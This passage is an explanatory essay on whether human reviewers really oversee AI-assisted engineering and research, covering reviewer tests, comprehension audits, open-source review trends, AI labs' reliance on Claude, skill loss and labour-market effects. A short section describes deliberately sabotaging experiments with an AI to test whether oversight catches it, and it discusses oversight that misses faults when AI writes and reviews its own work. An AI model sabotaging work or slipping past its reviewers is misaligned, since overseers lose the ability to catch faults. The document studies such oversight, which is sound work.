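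He also claims that oversight rules then make flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are. Officials can answer every complaint about an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person rather than on those who chose the algorithm.

The same could happen in an engineering firm. Suppose its engineers discover that a design tool ignores vibration, and a manager replies that this is acceptable because an engineer approves every drawing. If the engineers miss most vibration faults, requiring their approval keeps the tool in use without protecting customers. Green would have the firm fix the tool or stop using it. He thinks an algorithm is not ready for use if nobody trusts it without many human overrides.

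That conclusion is too strict for much engineering work. In the illustrative team, a third of the AI's drafts are flawed, but the reviewer catches 92 percent of those, so the team still saves time on a wide range of tasks. When a bracket is rejected, the firm loses some hours of work, whereas a wrong bail decision can put someone in jail. However, the saving depends on the reviewer's catch rate, so a firm that hasn't measured its own can't assume it will save time too.

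Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they argue against dismissing oversight before researchers have settled what makes it effective. Both they and Green cite a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments on prediction. A judge can't check a prediction about a defendant by calculation, but an engineer can often settle a disagreement with the AI by recalculating the stress.

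Green proposes that government agencies first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. A firm could adopt the first step by asking, before it buys a tool, for evidence that its reviewers catch faults.

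### Why an approval rate proves nothing

The rate at which reviewers approve drafts is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is almost useless by itself. Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 drafts, 33 of them flawed, and each approves 70.

| How the reviewer chooses the 30 drafts to reject | Flawed drafts among the 70 approved |
|---|---|
| Rejects only flawed drafts | 3 |
| Rejects at random | About 23 |
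| Rejects only good drafts, because they look unfamiliar | 33 |

A manager who sees only the 70 percent can't tell these reviewers apart. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. One example is the rise in approvals of AI-written changes to open-source projects during 2025.

If only 5 percent of an AI's drafts are flawed, a perfect reviewer approves 95 percent of them. She could disagree more often only by rejecting good work. Yet Green cites some official European and British guidance suggesting that regulators should regard an algorithm's decisions as solely automated if people agree with it too often.

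### Four tests

A firm can learn more by testing what people can do. The four tests below cover most of what the two sets of conditions require. The matches in the table are approximate, and nobody has tried the four tests together as a method.

| Test | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can she explain the design unaided? | Tracing | Epistemic access |
| Can she detect planted flaws? | Tracking of the facts | Epistemic access and self-control |
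| Can she refuse without penalty? | Tracking of her reasons | Self-control and fitting intentions |
| Can she change the outcome? | Tracking of her reasons | Causal power |

**Explaining the design.** The examiner should ask about cases that the draft doesn't cover, because an engineer can repeat that the bar is 27 mm thick without understanding why. For example, the examiner could ask what would happen if the guard forced the bracket to be 120 mm long instead of 100 mm. An engineer who understands the design can say without a computer that the bar would have to be about a fifth thicker, since the required thickness is proportional to the length. She should also be able to say what the bracket holds up, where the 2 kN load came from and which assumption worries her most.

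**Detecting planted flaws.** A colleague puts known flaws into some drafts without telling the reviewer which, and removes those drafts before anyone can build from them. Suppose the reviewer finds 30 of 40 planted flaws. Her detection rate is 75 percent, but with only 40 flaws the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 86 percent.

That range makes a large practical difference. Under the illustrative cost rule, with a reviewer who rejects no good drafts, the team saves time over working by hand if the loss from a flaw stays within a limit. That limit is 26 hours at a detection rate of 60 percent, 38 hours at 75 percent and 65 hours at 86 percent. Finding 120 of 160 flaws would narrow the interval to between 68 and 81 percent, but reviewing those 160 drafts at two hours each would take her eight full working weeks.

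A reviewer's average can also hide a serious weakness. She might find all 20 arithmetic errors but only 10 of the 20 missing requirements. Her rate for missing requirements would be 50 percent, with an interval from 30 to 70 percent. The firm should plant both kinds of flaw and count them separately. It should also record how many good drafts she rejects, because she could catch every flaw by rejecting every draft.

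If planted flaws are common, the reviewer may be more alert than usual and score higher than she would in ordinary work. If they are rare, the test takes a long time. With five drafts a week and a planted flaw in one of every 20, she would need 160 weeks to see 40. A small firm would have to pool the results of several reviewers and would learn less about each of them.

To test whether engineers can refuse an AI draft without penalty, the firm can look up what happened after past refusals. It can check whether the deadline moved, whether the manager took the drawing to someone more willing to approve it, and whether the engineer who refused got worse assignments afterwards. If there are no refusals, the drafts may all have been good or people may have been afraid to object, so someone has to ask the engineers in private.

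The penalty for rejecting a draft may also be built into the workflow. In the illustrative team, a reviewer who rejects a draft has to do eight hours of work by hand that she would avoid by approving it. This gives her a reason to approve doubtful drafts even if her manager never complains. The firm could give the rework to someone else or include time for it in her schedule.

**Changing the outcome.** The simplest test is a drill in which a reviewer rejects a harmless draft without warning and a colleague tracks what happens to it. If the printer makes the part anyway, or the AI keeps resubmitting the same design until another reviewer accepts it, her refusal was a pseudo-option.

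People may also feel less involved when they have no real choice. In an experiment on human oversight that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings only report what people felt, so they can't replace the drill.

An engineer can pass some of these tests and fail others. If she can explain the bracket and find its flaws but can't stop the printer, she is an adviser. Being able to stop the printer does little for safety if she can't tell a good bracket from a bad one.

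### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a detailed version of the first test, designed for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The work may consist of hundreds of code changes or AI sessions, and whoever directed it and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, however much the AI did.

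The auditors first learn how the company works, and then follow its projects. They select some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output. After studying the code and records in private, they call a meeting at short notice so that the team has little time to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defense. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and they must say if they learned something only after finishing the work.

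Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of understanding.

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, and how the team did the work | Thorough knowledge |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate care |
| Limited | The inside of an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

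The third tier allows for the fact that nobody fully understands modern AI models. In the first two, at least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. If an engineering firm adapted the tiers, its engineers might need to understand a stent's loads and limits deeply without having to explain why the language model proposed that shape.

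The team passes the audit, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. After a failure, the company has to pause releasing everything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, and the company may not discipline individuals for what the audit finds.

A fictional example in the proposal shows why the auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team's software ranks versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens if a run stops early, he says that the software leaves that run out of the ranking. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore rank first using scores for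 tests it never completed, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails, although someone had reviewed every change and the usual measures of the process looked good.

In another example, an engineer repeats a benchmark test after an odd result, reports only the second result and can't justify leaving out the first. He passes the audit because he understands what he did and can discuss the error. The audit deliberately separates understanding a decision from making a good one, so work containing a bad decision can pass. A company would still need planted flaws and ordinary technical checks.

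### The cost of the audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose these audits, but no AI company has tried them and the grading rules are untested. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits over about three months. They estimate that it would take some 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (about 45 hours per audit) and 150 hours of staff time, excluding training and setting up access.

That may be reasonable for a change to how a company trains its main model, but not for a bracket. Auditing 200 brackets at that rate would take about 9,000 hours, while engineers could design all 200 by hand in 1,600. An ordinary firm would need a much shorter version, perhaps ten minutes of questions about a few drawings each month. Bodkin and colleagues say the method may be hard to extend beyond the leading AI companies, because few people have the expertise to do the audits.

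Auditing a random sample takes less work than auditing everything. If a share *r* of the work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Finding a failure with 99 percent probability takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, but 90 if only 5 percent would. Even after 17 passes in a row, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16 percent.

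The pilot's designers acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that a low failure rate could mean either that the staff understand their work very well or that the auditors are asking the wrong questions. The auditors could check by examining a few people who had never worked on the project. If those people passed too, the audit would be measuring general competence or fluency instead of understanding of the work.

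The auditors may also have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer external auditors whom the company doesn't choose, with another body overseeing them. At present, companies would have to volunteer to be audited, and a company that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer.

### Human review in open-source AI projects

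Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes in 2,135 public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI to find out whether people are paying less attention. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before their methods could detect any AI use, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the last quarter, 17 percent of changes showed traces of AI, such as a label that a coding tool had added. The true share is higher because many uses of AI leave no trace.

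The table leaves out "fleet" accounts, which merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter, probably with automated tools. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, counting every change equally | 77 percent | 79 percent | 71 percent |
| Reviewed by a person, weighted by contributors | 70 to 74 percent | 78 percent | 78 percent |
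| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

With every change weighted equally, people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of about 8 percentage points over the later months. The gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. A few busy projects that merge many AI-assisted changes with little review probably account for most of the gap. The typical contributor therefore seems to work on a project that reviews both kinds equally often, but the unreviewed changes in the busy projects are still just as risky.

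Comments per line fell by more than half, but changes also became larger. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter and were almost identical with and without AI. Some of the extra lines may come from program-generated files, which are included in the count but which nobody would normally read. The evidence suggests that people look less closely at each line, much as they did at the company that doubled its output, but the fall in comments per line overstates the change.

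Fleet accounts received much less review. People reviewed about 20 percent of their merged changes in June 2026, down from roughly half in early 2024. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44 percent in June, so part of the fall comes from new projects entering the data. Bodkin and colleagues chose these accounts by volume and did not check how much AI the accounts used.

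None of these figures measures understanding, and undetected AI use makes the comparison less reliable. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using such figures only to decide where to audit.

### AI laboratories as the hardest case

These tests will probably be hardest to pass for companies that use AI to develop better AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. The company put the share at under 1 percent in February.

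The scale, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how much of a task AI does. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's work was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the output.

A supervisor could do all of that without understanding the work. Suppose she asks Claude to make a training program run faster. The first version fails its tests, so she tells Claude to try again. The second passes and she approves it, but she may have no idea why the program is faster or what it no longer checks. Another supervisor might read every line and be able to explain all of it. Both tasks would count as work that Claude leads, so the 26 percent measures how much work people delegate, not how much they understand.

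Anthropic also notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if she did her thinking outside the recorded session. People could rate a sample of the same tasks to measure that error, but they would need to know what happened outside the session.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how often people intervene in an AI's work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the closest available measure of understanding, but it has the same weakness, because an engineer can see a test fail and intervene without knowing why it failed.

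Some employees of AI companies say they are already losing track of their work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These people may not be typical. But Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that the whole company was moving towards a stage in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by Claude. People would set the aims and look only at exceptions, which would put most of the staff on the loop.

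The consequences of a missed fault are also harder to reverse than in most engineering. A workshop can replace a bracket that sags, but if a fault in a training program affects a new model, the company may have to retrain it, or may never notice the fault. If an AI writes the program, reviews it and summarises the results for the engineer, the same misunderstanding could affect all three steps.

The strongest reason to doubt that people need to understand all this work is that good tests can stop a dangerous system without that understanding. Engineers already depend on compilers and simulation software whose code they have never read. Similarly, a company could refuse to release a model that failed a safety test, even if nobody there could explain why it failed.

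Somebody has to understand the tests well enough to know what they leave out, and AI increasingly writes the tests too. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. Their standard may be too broad, since a company might be safe if its people understand the tests and safeguards deeply and the rest only generally. Nobody has compared the two approaches.

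Laboratories could plant flaws as well as ask for explanations. Chan and colleagues, whom Bodkin and colleagues cite, propose telling an AI to sabotage experiments and checking whether a company's oversight systems catch it. The proposal concentrates on automated systems, but a company could send some of the sabotaged experiments to the people who normally approve such work. If those people approved sabotaged experiments as often as unsabotaged ones, the company would know that they could not detect that kind of sabotage.

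## Effects on skills, jobs and wages

An engineer has to know a good deal about brackets to explain one, spot a planted flaw in it or finish the job when the AI fails. Engineers used to learn this mainly by designing brackets, and the AI now does much of that work. Gavin Halse, a chemical engineer who writes for Instrumentation.co.za, recalls that graduates typically spent about three years in training, often beside operators who knew their plants in detail. Many of those operators have now retired.

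### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same problem in factories and power plants in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers who distrust operators still leave them the tasks that are too hard to automate, as Licklider had noticed. The operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which is harder than their old job.

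An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when she takes over. That usually happens because something has gone wrong, and handling it requires above-average skill.

Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. Bainbridge argued that people remember what they use often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do so.

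AI drafting can reduce how much design practice an engineer gets. At a hypothetical firm that needs 200 brackets a year, an engineer who works alone designs all 200. If she instead reviews an AI's drafts and redoes the 30 percent she rejects, she designs 60. If a better AI produces flawed drafts only 5 percent of the time, and she catches and redoes 92 percent of those, she designs about nine, or one every five or six weeks. Those nine are probably harder than average, because the AI got them wrong.

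Bainbridge thought the first generation of automated plants was "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. Firms that use AI today may likewise be relying on the skills of engineers who learned their trade before it. If so, the early results of human review will look better than the later ones.

Some of Bainbridge's ironies of automation apply less to design work. An engineer can take hours to check a draft, whereas the operators she described couldn't check a computer's decisions as fast as it made them. She was also writing partly about physical skills such as timing, which a bracket designer doesn't need.

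### An experiment with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o assistant capable of writing both programs in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

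The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (*p* = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The AI group wasn't significantly faster (*p* = 0.391), partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

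The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how. This is a problem for augmented teams, because finding errors is the skill a reviewer needs most.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
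|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
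| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33 percent. The average for everyone in the table is 51 percent. Adding the gap between the two halves of the experiment to that average gives roughly 66 to 68 percent for people without AI, so those who used AI to understand the code apparently learned about as much as people without it. However, they chose how to use AI, so they may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Some of the groups are also tiny.

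The software developer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects that people are wrongly treating the paper as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber". The participants took the quiz straight after a single session, so nobody knows what either group remembered a month later. They earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged them from learning. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. The experiment also measured how people gain a skill, not how they lose one they already have.

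### Skill loss outside programming

The best-known evidence of actual skill loss comes from doctors. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

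Professional Go players, by contrast, seem to have become more skilled. In 2023, Minsu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues reported that the quality of players' moves had improved after AI programs surpassed the best humans. Players study with these programs but compete without them, so they regularly have to use what they have learned. They soon find out whether it works, whereas a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths may never learn that she missed one.

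In other studies people neither gained nor lost skills. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, who gave non-technical consultants an AI for data science. The consultants could do more technical work with the AI, but the new abilities disappeared when they no longer had it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

Users are mostly positive. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched survey answers from about 9,700 users with samples of their sessions. Of these users, 68 percent said they learned more with AI and 57 percent said it made their skills more valuable. Those who more often handed over whole tasks were about as likely as everyone else to report learning. Anthropic acknowledges that skills could still be eroding, since people were assessing themselves. Self-assessments can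 still be informative, because the group that learned less in Shen and Tamkin's experiment also reported learning less.

### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impractical, she suggested they practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't include faults that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to step in.

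Suppose the engineer at the firm with 200 brackets designs 20 of them unaided as practice, and a missed flaw takes 50 hours to put right. By the illustrative cost rule, a bracket takes 8.5 hours by hand and 7.1 with the AI, so the practice adds 28 hours a year. Each percentage point on her catch rate saves about 0.14 hours per draft, or 25 hours over the other 180 brackets. The practice therefore makes up for the added hours if it keeps her catch rate from falling by a little more than one point. Nobody has measured how much practice that takes, but 28 hours a year is little enough that a firm could reasonably try it.

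The firm would have to make sure the practice happens. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the next pilot despite clearer warnings. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to remedies such as training and written procedures, which can also make a problem worse. For example, a busy engineer might practise only on the easiest brackets, leading the firm to overestimate her skill.

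A firm could require junior engineers to draft their own solution before they see the AI's. They would get practice from struggling with the problem and feedback from comparing the two solutions. This takes almost as long as working without AI, so it makes most sense in an engineer's first few years. Nobody seems to have tested it in an engineering firm.

When a law firm's AI began writing first drafts, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting, according to a summary on the news site HeadTopics. The firm now has juniors and seniors correct the AI's drafts together. The juniors can hear why an experienced lawyer objects to a clause, which they might not learn from drafting alone. But they never write a draft from scratch, and Bainbridge's argument suggests they will remember less of what they only watch someone else do.

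Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that asking the AI for explanations until the code makes sense would be an even easier change. In their experiment, this took two to five minutes longer than having the AI write everything. A firm would still need to check occasionally what people can do unaided, because a clear explanation can make people overestimate their understanding.

### When AI raises or lowers wages

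Skill also affects what an employer will pay for a person's work. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which ones a machine takes over. Suppose a design takes an engineer eight hours, five for drafting and three for framing and review. If an AI does the drafting at no cost and without mistakes, each design takes three hours of her time. If the price of a design is proportional to the cost of her labour, it falls by 62.5 percent.

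The effect on engineers as a group depends on how many more designs customers buy. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε stays constant, the number of designs rises by a factor of (8/3)^ε and total engineering hours change by a factor of (8/3)^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity ε | Designs sold | Hours of engineering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as many | 0.6 times as many |
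| 1 | 2.7 times as many | The same |
| 1.5 | 4.4 times as many | 1.6 times as many |

In the last row, the AI complements engineers, so firms want more of their time and wages will probably rise until more people enter the profession. In the first row, the same AI does the same task, but firms need fewer engineers and wages will probably fall.

If the AI takes over framing and review as well, the outcome no longer depends on ε. Suppose a complete AI design of equal quality sells for $40. A customer who would accept either won't pay an engineer more than $40 for a design that takes her eight hours, so her wage can't exceed $5 an hour. Cheaper designs may still benefit everyone who buys them.

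The model treats all engineers alike, but a junior engineer may have done the five hours of drafting and a senior engineer the three hours of framing and review. The senior engineer could then earn more while the junior engineer loses her job, even if total hours rise.

### The Turing Trap

Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes the best-known economic case for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson argues that the more closely AI imitates people, the more easily it can replace them. Workers then lose the power to bargain for a share of what they produce, and their incomes depend on whoever controls the machines. He calls this a trap because people without economic power also tend to lose the political power they would need to change the arrangement.

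His argument about power depends partly on where knowledge is held. An engineer who knows why a belt drifts can ask for higher pay, or leave and take that knowledge with her. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place.

He also argues that augmentation creates more value. Suppose the ancient Greeks had built machines that did all their work, from herding sheep to repairing carts. They would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, because most of the value the economy has created since then comes from new goods, not cheaper versions of old ones. This is a good argument against AI that only imitates what people do today, but it is weaker against AI that can invent, since machines that invented new goods might also make them without people.

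Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments all have too much reason to automate. Researchers find copying a human ability a convenient goal because they know somebody can already do it. Managers find it easier to replace one task at a time than to redesign a business, and labour is often their largest cost. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

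He illustrates the tax problem with two companies that each earn $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The first generates more tax because its workers pay tax too. But it also produces more income, since it pays wages on top of the same profit. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the tax system favours automation, though the difference in tax rates is better evidence for that claim.

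He doesn't want to slow AI down or have officials choose which technologies to allow, because most can both augment and replace people. He would tax income from work and capital more equally, or even tax work less, and subsidise training. In 2023 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson also proposed equal tax treatment, along with public money for research on tools that complement workers, a government centre of AI expertise and limits on monitoring employees. Equal taxes would be fairly easy to define, but the managers of a research fund would have to predict which tools will complement people. Judging by the model above, that depends on customers as much as on the tool.

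Unger and Narayanan would rather change what AI developers build. They blame the emphasis on total automation partly on economic incentives and the culture of computer science. Their alternative includes "white box" agents, which show their intermediate steps. They contrast these with imagined coding agents that produce only finished programs in machine language. Programmers couldn't read or correct that output, and Unger and Narayanan think such agents would replace programmers instead of helping them.

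Developers have plenty of data for training white-box agents to write software, because public code collections record many of the steps in writing it. Law and medicine have nothing comparable. Companies are already collecting such records in other occupations, often to automate the work. Unger and Narayanan admit this. It is a serious problem for their plan because the data that would help an AI explain each step to a lawyer could also help automate the lawyer's work.

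### Two objections

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, reply that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation made that knowledge less valuable, but let many people without it drive passengers for a living. If developers had avoided the technology because it copied a human skill, those people would have missed that opportunity.

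Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a sales representative at Anthropic who used AI to build a dashboard and a system for tracking sales in three to four hours. The AI augmented the sales representative's work but automated work that a programmer might otherwise have done.

This reply shows that developers can't judge a tool only by whether it imitates people, but it doesn't show that workers gain overall. The new drivers might earn less than the old ones, or lose their own jobs to self-driving cars. Brynjolfsson could also accept the taxi example, because he judges technologies by their effect on bargaining power, which here moved from one group of workers to a larger one.

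Another objection is that augmentation is only a stage on the way to automation. Licklider himself expected the partnership between people and computers to end eventually. Every correction an engineer makes to a draft can help train the next model, and the records that white-box agents need would speed this up.

In the task model, rising pay for reviewers doesn't show that their jobs are safe. With ε = 1.5, demand for engineers' time rises to 1.6 times its original level when each design needs three hours of it, and to 2.8 times when each needs only one. But once the AI can do that last hour of work too, wages fall to the cost of using the AI.

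The last human task may be hard to automate, which casts doubt on this objection. Customers or regulators may insist that a person take responsibility for the bracket, and new products keep creating new tasks. Brynjolfsson cites research finding that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. However, new occupations help people only as long as AI can't do them too. Even a temporary period of augmentation would cover most of an engineer's career if it lasted 30 years.

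### How people use Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how much use of Claude is augmentation and how much is automation. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported that augmentation made up just over half of conversations on Claude.ai. Automation was more common when companies' own software sent requests to Claude. Anthropic has published more editions since, but the main text of the June report gives no overall figure.

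Anthropic's labels "augmentation" and "automation" describe how someone uses Claude in a conversation, not how the conversation affects anyone's job. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user learns something, refines a task with Claude or gets feedback. It counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and contributes little else, or if the exchange is a "feedback loop", as when someone has Claude edit an email and then make it more casual. If an engineer frames a problem for Claude, rejects the draft and asks for a thicker rib, the conversation might well count as automation, although she controls the design. A conversation in which a manager learned from Claude how to do an employee's job would count as augmentation, even if the manager then dismissed the employee.

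How much people go back and forth with AI also depends on the product. When people use the chat website or Anthropic's Cowork tool to write a blog post or article, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, which can work for long periods by itself, the median session that produces one has a single human prompt. As people move to such tools, the share of automated use may rise even if they do the same jobs and check the results just as carefully afterwards.

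People who used Claude in more automated ways were more optimistic about pay, job security and finding another job, perhaps because enthusiasts delegate more. Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent. About 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers, so the sample doesn't represent the workforce as a whole.

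### Young workers

Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied employment using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In 2025 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed work, after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In an August 2026 update they found no widespread loss of jobs, but the gap for young workers had grown to 19 percent.

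The 19 percent gap is measured relative to the comparison group, so it isn't the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10 percent, for example, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11 percent. Firms can produce such a gap without dismissing anyone, by not replacing young people who leave or get promoted.

The 2025 analysis also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate, which is what Brynjolfsson's argument predicts. But the distinction comes from the Economic Index, so the problems with those labels apply here too. Firms adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employed, and pay changed little.

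Remote work could also explain some of the gap. Most of the jobs that AI can help with are computer work that people can often do from home. Beginners learn a lot from the colleagues around them, so a firm whose staff work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. That would reduce employment of young people in these occupations even without AI. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that their result held when they excluded jobs suited to remote work, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But few of the jobs most exposed to AI remain after that exclusion, so the test can't rule out a substantial effect in the jobs it excluded.

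Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, about two thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Only two had dismissed people because AI had taken over their whole job, while ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce it and provide technical support.

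Nine companies had cut back on contractors. One financial firm dropped well over a hundred programmers and data processors based abroad. Firms had often outsourced such tasks because they were easy to specify, which also made it possible to hand them to an AI. Statistics that cover only a company's own employees, or only one country's workers, would miss many of these losses.

The companies were all Anthropic's customers, and the researchers didn't choose them at random. The interviewees were also guessing how many people they would have hired without AI. Still, their answers fit the payroll data, since reduced hiring hurts people looking for a first job more than those who already have jobs.

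Anthropic's own hiring has changed in the same direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than before. Financial Express reports that the share fell from 27 to 9 percent. Unless total technical hiring has at least tripled, the company now hires fewer junior technical staff. Its hiring managers increasingly favour autonomy and judgement over technical knowledge.

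Those managers want the abilities that people usually develop during their first years in a job. Brynjolfsson notes that companies have too little reason to train people, because a trained employee can take her skills to a competitor. Junior engineers used to cover some of the cost of their training by doing useful drafting. If an AI does the drafting more cheaply, a firm can save money by hiring only experienced engineers whom other firms have trained. If every firm does this, there will eventually be too few people who can frame and review a design. Governments could subsidise training, as Brynjolfsson suggests, but this would do little good if trainees spent their time approving an AI's drafts.
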